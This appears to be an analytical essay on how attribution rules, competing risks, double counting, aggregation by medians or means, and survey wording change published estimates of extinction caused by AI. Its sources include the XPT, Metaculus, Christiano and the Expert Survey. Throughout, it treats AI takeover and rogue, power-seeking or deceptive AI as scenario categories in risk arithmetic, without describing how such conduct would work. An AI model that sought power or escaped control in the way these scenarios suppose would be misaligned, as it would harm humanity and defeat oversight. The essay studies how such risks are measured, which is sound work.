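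Bales recognises that interactions can also reduce harm. A dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI, which could prevent other disasters, and AI might make some states better at responding to crises. He sets these possibilities aside to examine how things could go badly wrong, and he claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study. His argument gives a reason to expect more disasters that would not have happened without AI, but it doesn't establish that AI raises total risk, which would require subtracting the disasters that AI prevents.

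Most of the catastrophes Bales describes are also not extinctions. In one, a few people, companies or states gain extreme and lasting power. Another is gradual disempowerment, driven by competition between institutions that rely on AI. Humanity could survive both for a very long time. Extinction is more likely in his third scenario, in which AI systems seize power. He argues that a weakened society would be easier to take over, especially if it had already given AI most of the control. The earlier harms would then make a takeover more likely, so an estimate of the probability of takeover would already include their effect.

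## How the attribution rule changes the total: a worked calculation

A forecaster who has a probability for every way humanity could die out can apply any attribution rule to the list. The estimate of extinction from AI is then a sum:

P(extinction from AI) = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

Each p is the probability of one scenario, and each r is 1 if the rule counts that scenario as caused by AI and 0 if it doesn't. Methods that divide the credit, such as Shapley's, would allow values in between. Changing the rule changes only the r's, so the estimate can change while the forecaster's beliefs about the future stay the same.

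The sum is correct only if the scenarios don't overlap and none is missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that occur along with a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe and those that occur without one, such as gradual disempowerment. Leaving out the second group is legitimate only for someone who explicitly assumes its probability is zero. Scenarios are also easy to omit by accident. *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tool that adds up a user's probabilities for AI-caused and other catastrophes. While building it, its makers realised they had been assuming that dangerous AI systems would want the disaster. They had hardly considered that powerful, otherwise aligned systems might cause one by mistake, which they afterwards thought considerably more likely.

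### Ten thousand imagined futures

In this example, 500 of 10,000 equally likely futures end in human extinction by some fixed date. The numbers are invented to show how the arithmetic works and are not evidence about the real risk.

| How humanity dies out | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI acts against everyone's wishes | 200 |
| People kill everyone with AI they could not have done without | 50 |
| The same, but AI's part ended more than a year earlier | 30 |
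| People use AI to kill everyone but would have succeeded anyway | 20 |
| Automated weapons turn a war into extinction | 60 |
| A war kills everyone, and the AI in it changed nothing | 30 |
| An AI-run economy displaces humans without anyone's intent | 70 |
| Something happens that doesn't involve AI | 40 |

Different rules give the following estimates:

| Rule | Futures counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
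| AI against everyone's wishes | 200 | 2.0% |
| AI, with no human intent to kill | 200 + 70 = 270 | 2.7% |
| But-for test with a one-year window | 200 + 50 + 60 + 70 = 380 | 3.8% |
| But-for test without the window | 380 + 30 = 410 | 4.1% |
| Any AI involvement | 410 + 20 + 30 = 460 | 4.6% |
| All extinctions | 460 + 40 = 500 | 5.0% |

The largest increase, from 2.7% to 3.8%, comes from adding the wars that automated weapons make fatal and the attacks that people could not have carried out without AI. The one-year window removes only 0.3 percentage points here, but if the 50 and the 30 were swapped, it would lower the estimate from 4.1% to 3.6%.

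Small differences in a rule's wording can change the estimate as much as the choice of rule. The 2.7% estimate excludes the 60 futures with automated-weapons wars because the people fighting those wars intended to kill their enemies. If the rule excluded only cases where someone intended to kill everyone, those futures would count and the estimate would be 3.3%.

A principal-cause test could give anything from 2.0% to 4.1%, depending on who applies it. A judge who blames people or institutions whenever they played a substantial part would attribute the attacks to the attackers, the wars to governments and the economic displacement to competition between companies. That would leave only the 200 futures in which AI acted against everyone's wishes, or 2.0%. A judge who names AI whenever the extinction could not have happened without it would count 410 futures, or 4.1%. A judge who blames people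 for deliberate attacks but AI for the wars and the economic displacement would get 3.3%.

The judges disagree about 210 futures. A forecaster who thinks AI has an even chance of being named as the cause in each would count half of them, giving an estimate of about 3.05%. Here r is the probability that the judge will count the scenario, not a share of the credit. If the forecaster then learned that the judge prefers to blame technology, they could raise the estimate to 4.1% without becoming more worried about AI.

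Published formulas can have an attribution rule built into them too. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the risk from transformative AI, meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than humans. Their formula is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over important decisions, and p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing. p₄ is the probability that an AI that starts with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. "Doom" here includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

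The formula leaves out misuse, because both of its paths require a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and say that the total risk from transformative AI must therefore be higher. But they choose illustrative values to reproduce well-known estimates, including the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, for which they use a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives and 10% for each of the other three probabilities. The XPT's rule also counts misuse and wars that would not have happened without AI. By matching the superforecasters' whole estimate, Growiec and Prettner attribute all of it to takeovers, when some of it may come from these other scenarios. In the imagined futures, the same mistake would raise the estimated risk of AI acting against everyone's wishes from 2.0% to 3.8%.

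### Dependence on the mix of risks

How far a wider rule raises an estimate depends on how the forecaster divides the risk between scenarios. If loss of control makes up a share s of someone's AI-related risk, widening the rule from loss of control to all AI-related extinctions multiplies the estimate by 1/s. Two invented forecasters show how much this can vary:

| Loss of control's share | Loss of control only | All AI-related extinctions | Multiplied by |
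|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 5 |

The wider rule raises the higher estimate from 9% to 10% and the lower one from 0.2% to 1%, a fivefold increase. It also changes the ratio between them. The higher estimate is 45 times the lower if both forecasters count only loss of control, but 10 times the lower if both use the wider rule. If the more worried forecaster uses the narrow rule and the other uses the wider one, the ratio is 9, which makes their disagreement look smaller than under either shared rule.

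High estimates don't always include a large share for loss of control. Someone could put the chance of AI-related extinction at 10% but think that people would most likely cause it deliberately, so their narrow estimate might be only 2%. Nobody can convert a published number from one rule to another without knowing how the probability is divided among causes. But no attribution rule can raise an estimate above the same person's probability of extinction from all causes. A wider rule could add at most 0.01 percentage points to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

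The mix may also change with the deadline. A forecaster might think that any extinction from AI before 2030 would probably come from misuse, because AI systems could help people build weapons before they could defeat humanity on their own. The same forecaster might expect loss of control to dominate by 2100. Widening the rule to include misuse could then multiply the 2030 estimate by 5 and the 2100 estimate by 1.1. Assuming that someone builds superintelligence would also usually change the mix, because it would increase the probability of loss of control more than the probability that a sect uses a chatbot to design a virus.

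Safety progress also changes the mix of futures. If better alignment methods prevented half of the 200 imagined futures in which AI acts against everyone's wishes, the narrowest estimate would fall by half, from 2.0% to 1.0%. The but-for estimate without a time limit would fall by about a quarter, from 4.1% to 3.1%. Two people who agreed on what the methods achieved could therefore disagree about whether the methods had halved the risk of extinction from AI.

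### Causes that compete

Humanity can die out only once, so if people use AI to kill everyone in 2040, AI can't do so against everyone's wishes in 2060. Medical statisticians call such causes competing risks, because a patient who dies of one disease can't die of another.

They describe each cause by its hazard, the rate at which it strikes among those who are still alive. *Competing risks and the clinical community* compares hazards to forces that pull a person out of their initial state and into one of the possible outcomes. The same method works when humanity is the patient. Let a be the yearly hazard of extinction through loss of control and m the yearly hazard of extinction through misuse, and suppose that both stay constant. The probability that humanity survives both for t years is

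e^(−(a + m)t).

To die from loss of control at time t, humanity must first survive until then, so the probability for each short interval is a times this number times the length of the interval. Adding up the intervals from now until year T gives

P(extinction through loss of control by T) = a/(a + m) × (1 − e^(−(a + m)T)).

The second factor is the probability that either cause has led to extinction by then, and the first is the share that belongs to loss of control. If misuse were impossible, m would be 0 and the formula would reduce to 1 − e^(−aT). Over 50 years, with the same hazard for both causes, the results are:

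| Yearly hazard of each cause | Loss of control, with misuse possible | Loss of control, with misuse impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.02% | 0.990% | 0.995% |

At a yearly hazard of 2%, misuse lowers the probability of extinction through loss of control by 20 percentage points, because in many futures misuse causes extinction first. At 0.02%, the difference is close to zero, because hardly any futures would contain both. Competing causes therefore matter a great deal for estimates above 50%, but they matter little for estimates around 10%, unless the other risks are much larger, and can be ignored for estimates as low as the XPT superforecasters'.

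Those people need to know which of the two numbers a question asks for. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns against a common calculation that treats kidney patients who have a competing event as if they had merely left the study. Researchers have interpreted the result as the probability in "an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist". In the first row of the table, 63% is the probability in that ideal world and 43% is the probability in the actual one. A forecaster asked for the chance that AI escapes control and kills everyone within 50 years should answer 43%, but might answer 63% after thinking about that danger alone.

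Treating the probability of each danger alone as its actual-world probability also gives the wrong total when the two are added. A forecaster who considers each danger alone would give 63% for loss of control and 63% for misuse, which add up to 126%. The actual-world probabilities are 43% each, and their sum, 86%, is the correct probability of extinction from either cause.

When causes compete, the estimate for one of them can rise even though the total risk falls. If governments prevent all misuse and the hazard of loss of control stays at 2% a year, the total risk falls from 86% to 63%. But the estimate for loss of control rises from 43% to 63%, because more futures last long enough for it to happen. Under a but-for rule that includes misuse, the estimate falls along with the total.

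The formula assumes constant hazards, but the order in which dangers arrive also affects how much each contributes. If misuse has a 20% chance of causing extinction before 2050, and loss of control has a 20% chance of causing it later if humanity is still alive, the overall chance of extinction from loss of control is only 16%. If the order were reversed, the overall chance would be 16% for misuse and 20% for loss of control.

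It is much harder to establish whether preventing misuse would leave the other hazard unchanged. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains the problem for cancer patients, some of whom die from a recurrence and others from the treatment. Nobody can observe when a patient who died from a recurrence would otherwise have died from the treatment. Statisticians could calculate this if they assumed that the causes were independent, but they can't test that assumption with the data.

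We have no data on past extinctions from AI, and there are good reasons to expect the causes to be linked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that even when the branches of a calculation don't overlap, the mechanisms behind them may interact. For example, competitive pressure may weaken safeguards, and a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment. Security measures that stop terrorists from stealing a powerful model might also stop the model from escaping. If preventing misuse halved the hazard of loss of control to 1% a year, the 50-year estimate for loss of control would be 39%, slightly below the original 43% instead of far above it.

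### One extinction in two rows of a table

Tables of global risks usually have separate rows for AI, pandemics and nuclear war. An AI-assisted pandemic fits in both the AI and pandemic rows, so anyone who adds up the rows may count it twice. Unlike competition between causes, this double counting doesn't go away when the probabilities are small.

Suppose that all the deliberate attacks in the imagined futures use pathogens, and that the 200 futures in which AI acts against everyone's wishes involve neither a pandemic nor a war. The AI row uses the but-for test without a time limit. The table below compares putting each extinction in every row that fits with two ways of putting it in only one:

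| Row | Every row that fits | AI takes priority | AI gets only what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Pandemics | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| War | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Sum | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The first sum is too high by 1.4 percentage points because 80 pandemics and 60 wars are counted twice. Either order of priority corrects the total, but AI accounts for 82% of the risk under one order and 54% under the other, and the pandemic row differs by a factor of five. A reader who compares only the AI and pandemic rows could reach quite different conclusions about which danger is greater, depending on which order the bookkeeping uses.

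The example is also unrealistically simple because it assumes that the 200 futures involve no pandemics or wars. An AI acting against everyone's wishes might well use a virus to kill people. Its attack would then fit the pandemic row too, even though nobody had misused anything.

The XPT's questions allowed this kind of overlap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the organisers asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" instead of nuclear war, partly so that forecasters would include terrorist attacks. They used the same but-for test and one-year limit for nuclear weapons and AI, so an extinction that required both would count under both questions. The participants had such cases in mind. Hadshar reports that teams discussing how AI could cause a catastrophe mentioned nuclear and biological weapons, and that forecasters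 on the nuclear questions listed the effect of transformative AI among their uncertainties.

A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* described a war that would fit at least three rows. Countries that fired all their strategic nuclear weapons might also release pandemic bioweapons and send drone swarms, which could kill survivors in bunkers. Together these weapons might cause an extinction that none could cause alone. A reply in the same discussion put the chance of nuclear weapons causing extinction by 2100 below 0.1%, but only for cases where they did so alone and directly. That restriction would exclude the commenter's war from the nuclear row. If every other row had the same restriction, the war would not appear in any row, and the sum of the rows would be too low.

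Tables of catastrophes have another problem, which a commenter on Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021) pointed out. A nuclear catastrophe could happen in 2030 and an unrelated biological one in 2060, so two rows can both come true. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore lower than the sum of the rows. Extinction can't happen twice, so rows for extinction overlap only when one event fits several of them.

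### Why the XPT's rows don't match its total

The XPT's superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from all causes as well as from particular hazards. These are their medians for 2100:

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
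| Sum of the rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

The rows for catastrophe add up to 88% of the separate total for catastrophe, but the rows for extinction add up to only 47% of the separate total for extinction. AI's share of extinction risk is therefore 38% if one divides by the separate total, or 81% if one divides by the sum of the rows.

Double counting can't explain the shortfall, because it would make the sum too high. If the numbers came from one person with consistent beliefs, removing the overlap could only widen the gap. The overlap would also have to be small, because even if every nuclear and pathogen extinction were also due to AI, the corrected sum would be at least 0.38%.

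The missing half could come from dangers that have no row of their own, such as nanotechnology, several weapons used together or something nobody has thought of. Some of these might involve AI in ways that forecasters did not include in their answers about AI. The answers may also be inconsistent because of how the questions were asked. Hadshar notes that the organisers asked for the total directly instead of calculating it from the rows. The pathogen estimates came from a separate survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders were worried about spreading dangerous information.

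But the gap could also appear if every forecaster were consistent, because medians don't add up as probabilities do. Suppose three people each give a 1% chance of extinction. The first attributes all of it to AI, the second to nuclear weapons and the third to pathogens. The median for each hazard is 0%, since two of the three people give it 0%, but the median total is 1%. The medians for the hazards can also add up to more than the median total. If each person gives 0% to a different hazard and 1% to each of the other two, the median for every hazard is 1%. These medians add up to 3%, although all three people put the total at 2%.

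Averages don't have this defect. In the first example, the average for each hazard is a third of 1%, and the three add up to the correct total. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, calculated both medians and averages for all the XPT's participants, including the experts. He converted their forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks and left out anyone who had answered exactly 0. The results for the three hazards in the main tournament were:

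| Yearly extinction risk | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.00128% | 0.0208% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.00006% | 0.0084% |
| Sum of the rows | 0.0142% | 0.149% |
| Total, asked separately | 0.0287% | 0.165% |

The medians add up to half of the median total, much as they did for the superforecasters alone. The averages add up to 90% of the average total, leaving a plausible 10% for pathogens and unlisted dangers. Putting the zeros back would hardly change that percentage. So most of the gap between the sum of the medians and the median total probably comes from using medians, not from a large risk that the forecasters forgot to list. Grilo's figures don't show whether this is true of the superforecasters alone, because the figures also include experts, who gave much higher estimates.

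The choice between medians and averages also affects AI's share of the total, which is 45% by the medians and 73% by the averages, although the participants, answers and attribution rule are the same. Neither percentage is clearly right. A few extreme answers can have a large effect on an average, and the highest yearly estimate for AI was 3.19%, equivalent to about a 92% chance of extinction by 2100. Medians limit their effect but may combine one person's view of AI with another's view of nuclear weapons.

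The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk. Giving more weight to the best forecasters therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because their records so far don't show whose division of the risk between AI and other hazards to trust. The cleanest solution would be to calculate AI's share separately for each participant and then combine the shares.

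Taking each row from specialists in that hazard causes a different problem, because the rows then come from different groups of people. The XPT's nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons a 0.55% chance of causing extinction by 2100, compared with 0.19% among experts in other fields and 0.7% among general experts on existential risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A table that combined the nuclear experts' 0.55% with the AI experts' 3% would not describe any particular person's beliefs, and AI's share of the total would depend partly on who chose to specialise in which hazard.

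### Metaculus's division of extinction risk

Metaculus's Ragnarök questions provide another way to divide the risk, by principal cause. They define "near extinction" as the death of at least 10% of people within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. At today's population, up to about 400 million people could survive, far more than the XPT's limit of 5,000.

Tamay published September 2023 forecasts of the risk of near extinction by 2100, weighting forecasters by their track records. The estimated risk was 3.39% from AI, 0.07% from engineered pathogens, 0.06% from nuclear war, 0.01% from nanotechnology and 0.13% from other causes, while the risk from climate change rounded to zero. These add up to 3.66%, so AI accounted for about 93% of the total. The text still gave a total of about 1.9%, less than the figure for AI alone. That total matches the rows from June 2022, so Tamay had presumably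 updated the table but not the text.

Growiec and Prettner report that by March 2026 the forecasts put the probability of extinction or near extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That is about 60% of the total. The 2023 and 2026 figures may combine forecasters' answers in different ways, so the lower share in 2026 doesn't show that people had become less worried about AI relative to other dangers.

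Taken at face value, the later figures limit how much a wider attribution rule could raise the estimate. If every case where AI is the principal cause also passes the but-for test, the but-for estimate must lie between 3% and the total of 5%. It would reach 5% only if none of the remaining pandemics, wars and other disasters would have caused extinction without AI. Changing from a principal-cause rule to a but-for rule could therefore multiply the estimate from these forecasts by at most 1.7.

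That calculation requires the part and the whole to be consistent, and Metaculus forecasts often aren't. The site's main extinction question, by jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, had a forecast of 1% from about 1,700 people. On lbiii's question about AI reducing the population below 5,000, 76 people gave a forecast of 2%. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since a population of 4,000 is not extinct, but reconciling them means believing that humanity has at least an even chance of surviving after AI has killed almost everyone. More likely, the two questions attracted different people.

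A reader made the opposite mistake with an earlier version of Tamay's table. The rows for catastrophe added up to about 14%, and he thought the separate forecast for any catastrophe was also 14%. He asked whether this meant forecasters saw little danger from unknown sources. Another commenter warned against that conclusion because different people had answered each question. Someone who worked with Metaculus said the separate forecast was higher than 14%.

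Forecasters may also have a reason to understate the probability of extinction, because they gain points if they correctly predict survival but won't be alive to care if they are wrong. Growiec and Prettner quote a warning that Metaculus's predictions are probably too optimistic for this reason. Pablo, another commenter on Tamay's table, thought the incentive too weak to matter for questions about 2100. He estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 that a forecaster would be alive to collect the points, that the site would still exist, and that the forecaster would still want them, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the incentive. If the bias exists and lowers every row by the same proportion, the 5% total is too low but AI's 60% share is unaffected.

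## What surveys and forecasts show about the size of the effect

Few people who estimate the risk from AI publish how much of it comes from each cause. Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, did so in 2023. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of this, 11 percentage points came from AI takeover, which he defined as the world ending up governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us. The other 9 points came from causes such as terrorism or a more destructive war. His estimate is therefore 11% if only deaths from takeover count, and 20%, or 1.8 times as high, if deaths from the other causes count too.

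Christiano did not divide the 9 points any further. They include deaths that follow directly from building AI, and deaths in a period of rapid change soon afterwards, caused by other technologies that AI helped develop faster. He wrote that he wouldn't describe the second kind as "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting. His own rule would therefore give a number between 11% and 20%. The but-for test would probably give one close to 20%, because the rapid change would not have happened without AI. It would leave out only the wars and attacks that would have killed most people in that decade anyway.

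He also estimated the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years, which includes outcomes that people survive:

| Outcome | Through AI takeover | In other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most humans die | 11% | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged | 22% | 24% | 46% |

The 24% consists of the same 9% for deaths plus 15% for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. Including causes other than takeover roughly doubles the estimate in either row, and broadening the outcome beyond deaths roughly doubles it in either column. Two people who quote Christiano's 11% and his 46% can therefore seem to disagree by a factor of four, even though both are reporting his beliefs.

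None of these numbers is an estimate of extinction in the strict sense. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, and he expected that many people might survive a takeover because AI systems could care about humans a little. He also told readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, a variation as large as the effect of the attribution rule.

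A commenter who replied to Christiano gave estimates that show a smaller effect. They put AI takeover at 24% and doom from either takeover or misuse at 31%, so including misuse multiplied the estimate by only 1.3. They also assigned 33% to futures that fit none of the categories, and an attribution rule can't be applied to those futures until someone describes them.

Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. In a footnote to his September 2026 warning about loss of control, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November he thought the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions that slowed them down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*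 (thezvi, 2026) quotes both November remarks.

Christiano's newer numbers are for loss of control, not deaths, and he gave no matching number for war or terrorism. In 2023 he put the probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, with no calendar deadline. He now puts the probability of loss of control within three years at 15%. If his estimate of the risk from other causes has risen more slowly, takeover now makes up a larger share of his total, and the attribution rule would change his estimate by less than a factor of 1.8.

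### Three wordings in the Expert Survey

A survey can test how much the named cause matters by giving different wordings to different people. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016, did this in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the two rounds in a paper that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part. The organisers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigned each respondent one version of the question:

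| Cause named in the question | Round | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

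Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so respondents should have given a lower probability for the version about control than for the one about AI advances in general. Only those who thought there was no other way should have given the same probability for both. In both rounds, however, the version about control had the higher median and mean. The 100-year limit did lower the mean, as it should have.

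These results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, because nobody saw more than one version. The people who got the question about control might have been more worried to begin with, but random assignment makes a large difference of this kind unlikely. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations shows that, if the wording had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one in 2022 would arise by chance about one time in 12. For 2023, which had many more respondents, the chance is less than one in 100. The gap between the means in 2023 was 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5.5.

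Rounding explains part of the gap between the medians. People tend to give round answers such as 5% or 10%, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must belong to the question about control, since it is the only one with a median of 10%. If 2% of the people asked that question had answered 5% instead of 10%, their median would have fallen below 10%, probably to 5%. The means are a better guide to the size of the difference. In 2023, naming loss of control doubled the median but raised the mean by only about a fifth. Rounding doesn't explain why the answers moved in the wrong direction.

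Some respondents may have misread the question about control. Let F mean that humans fail to control AI and E that extinction or severe disempowerment follows from this failure. The question was about

P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E, given F).

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do, should answer 10%. A hurried reader might answer 20%, the probability of losing control, or 50%, the probability of extinction once control is lost. Either mistake would raise the mean. AI Impacts had volunteers think aloud while answering draft questions, which should have caught common misreadings, but some respondents may still have misread the question because it is long and mentions "human inability to control" before the outcome.

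### When naming a cause makes an event seem likelier

Psychologists have another explanation that doesn't assume anyone misread the question. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in the 1990s, people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than the event itself, so their answer depends on how much supporting evidence the description brings to mind. A general description such as "future AI advances" may make a reader think of better medicines and chatbots. "Human inability to control" suggests a specific way for AI to cause harm, one already familiar to many AI researchers.

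With this effect, people's estimates for the separate ways something could happen usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. The effect was stronger in the survey, where one part received a higher estimate than the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a well-known example of this in the early 1980s. They asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every flood in their question would also have counted in the first group's.

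Another result from the Expert Survey may reflect the same effect. The survey also asked respondents to assume that someone builds AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among its possible long-run impacts. In 2023, "extremely bad" impacts, for which the question gave human extinction as an example, received a mean of 9.0%. This was far below the mean of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", even though the "extremely bad" category seems at least as broad and assuming such powerful AI should, if anything, raise the estimate. Support theory would predict the lower figure, because the list also included good impacts and so reminded respondents of reasons to expect them. But the evidence for this explanation is weak, because the two means were much closer in 2022, at 14% and 15.7%.

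The reversal matters more than its cause for anyone comparing published estimates, because one group's estimate for loss of control may be higher than another's for all extinctions from AI even if both groups hold the same beliefs. The wording effect could also be hiding a large effect of the attribution rule. If AI researchers divided the risk as Christiano did in 2023, and their mean of 19.4% for loss of control reflected their beliefs, a consistent answer for AI advances in general would be about 35%, but they gave 16.2%.

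### The dispute over asking for probabilities

Critics think that nobody should ask AI researchers questions like these. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the Expert Survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and range of opinion normal in science, and gives respondents no chance to describe the risk in another way. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

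O'Donovan and colleagues ran their own survey in the summer of 2024, with 4,260 usable responses, and asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and 4.0% were about alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use, at 10.6%, and incorrect or inappropriate use, at 9.9%. One respondent wrote that their concern was people deploying systems much stupider than a superintelligence for their own benefit, not a superintelligence going rogue.

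The ranking is almost the opposite of what the Expert Survey would suggest, where naming loss of control raised people's estimates. But the two surveys measure different things. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction may still worry most about fake news, because it is already here. "Malicious use" in this survey also covers ordinary crime, not just attempts to kill everyone. The result therefore can't be used to divide a probability of extinction between misuse and loss of control. It does show that when researchers choose the subject themselves, many think of misuse by people before loss of control.

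AI Impacts accepts in its *FAQ* that researchers' forecasts are unreliable, but maintains that they are still worth having because policymakers have to act on some view of the future, and because the answers disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. It also rejects the suspicion that worried researchers skewed the result by being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of superhuman AI had the same median of 5%.

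Response rates are also in dispute, but both sides can be right because they count different responses. AI Impacts gives its own rate as 15% and that of O'Donovan and colleagues as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give theirs as 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who started their survey, whereas dividing the 4,260 usable responses by the 99,516 invitations gives 4.3%. AI Impacts' 15% also counts everyone who entered an answer, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison.

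A more damaging criticism is that people may say 5% when they mean something much smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who ran the XPT, some college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who haven't, and that nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. These points reasonably defend the survey's median, but if the answer format can change estimates that much, a difference of a few percentage points between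 two surveys is very weak evidence about attribution.

Most of these objections don't affect the comparison between the survey's own versions. Researchers were randomly assigned a version, so the gap between their answers is good evidence of how wording affects those answers, even if they know nothing about the future. The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much probability respondents put on each. This affects the interpretation more. AI Impacts also suggests that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment". If so, changing the outcome in a question could change which causes people consider, even when the attribution rule stays the same.

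The 2023 figures are already old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and described the results in its FAQ as "coming soon". A November 2026 study comparing human and machine estimates still used the 2023 answers.

### 241 language models and a single cause

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the Expert Survey's question about "future AI advances". The models' median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of them gave estimates between 0% and 70%.

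Kauk also had each model choose the most likely primary cause from four categories that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed in 2023:

| Cause | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | AI systems that people can't control, for example because they seek power or deceive | 88% |
| AI race | Competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control | 10% |
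| Organisational risks | Accidents, leaks and weak safety practices at the organisations that develop AI | 1% |
| Malicious use | People who deliberately use AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

The percentages are rounded, and a few answers did name malicious use. The percentages show how often models named each cause as the primary one, not each cause's share of the risk, because a forced choice records only which cause comes first and not how far it leads. Suppose that every model gave rogue AI a 40% share of the risk, an AI race 30%, and organisational risks and malicious use 15% each. All of them would name rogue AI as the primary cause, and malicious use would score 0%. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that excluding misuse from a definition of extinction from AI would barely change its estimated probability.

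Hendrycks's categories also overlap. A company racing its rivals might neglect security, allowing a terrorist to steal and release a model that nobody can then stop. If extinction followed, it would involve a race, a careless organisation, malicious use and a rogue AI. The definition of malicious use includes deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents. In the prompt, Kauk acknowledged that the causes can interact and told the models to choose the most important driver, which is a principal-cause test with no method for ranking the causes. Including permanent disempowerment in the question may also have favoured rogue AI, because it is easier to imagine humanity living for ever under AI systems than under a terrorist.

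The 241 answers are not independent judgements. Many of the models share training data, which may contain the survey's question and published answers to it, and developers also shape their models' output about AI risk. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appear in 18% of the models' explanations. Kauk concludes that the estimate plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' training. A large share of the writing about AI and extinction concerns loss of control, so a model could name it without having compared it with misuse.

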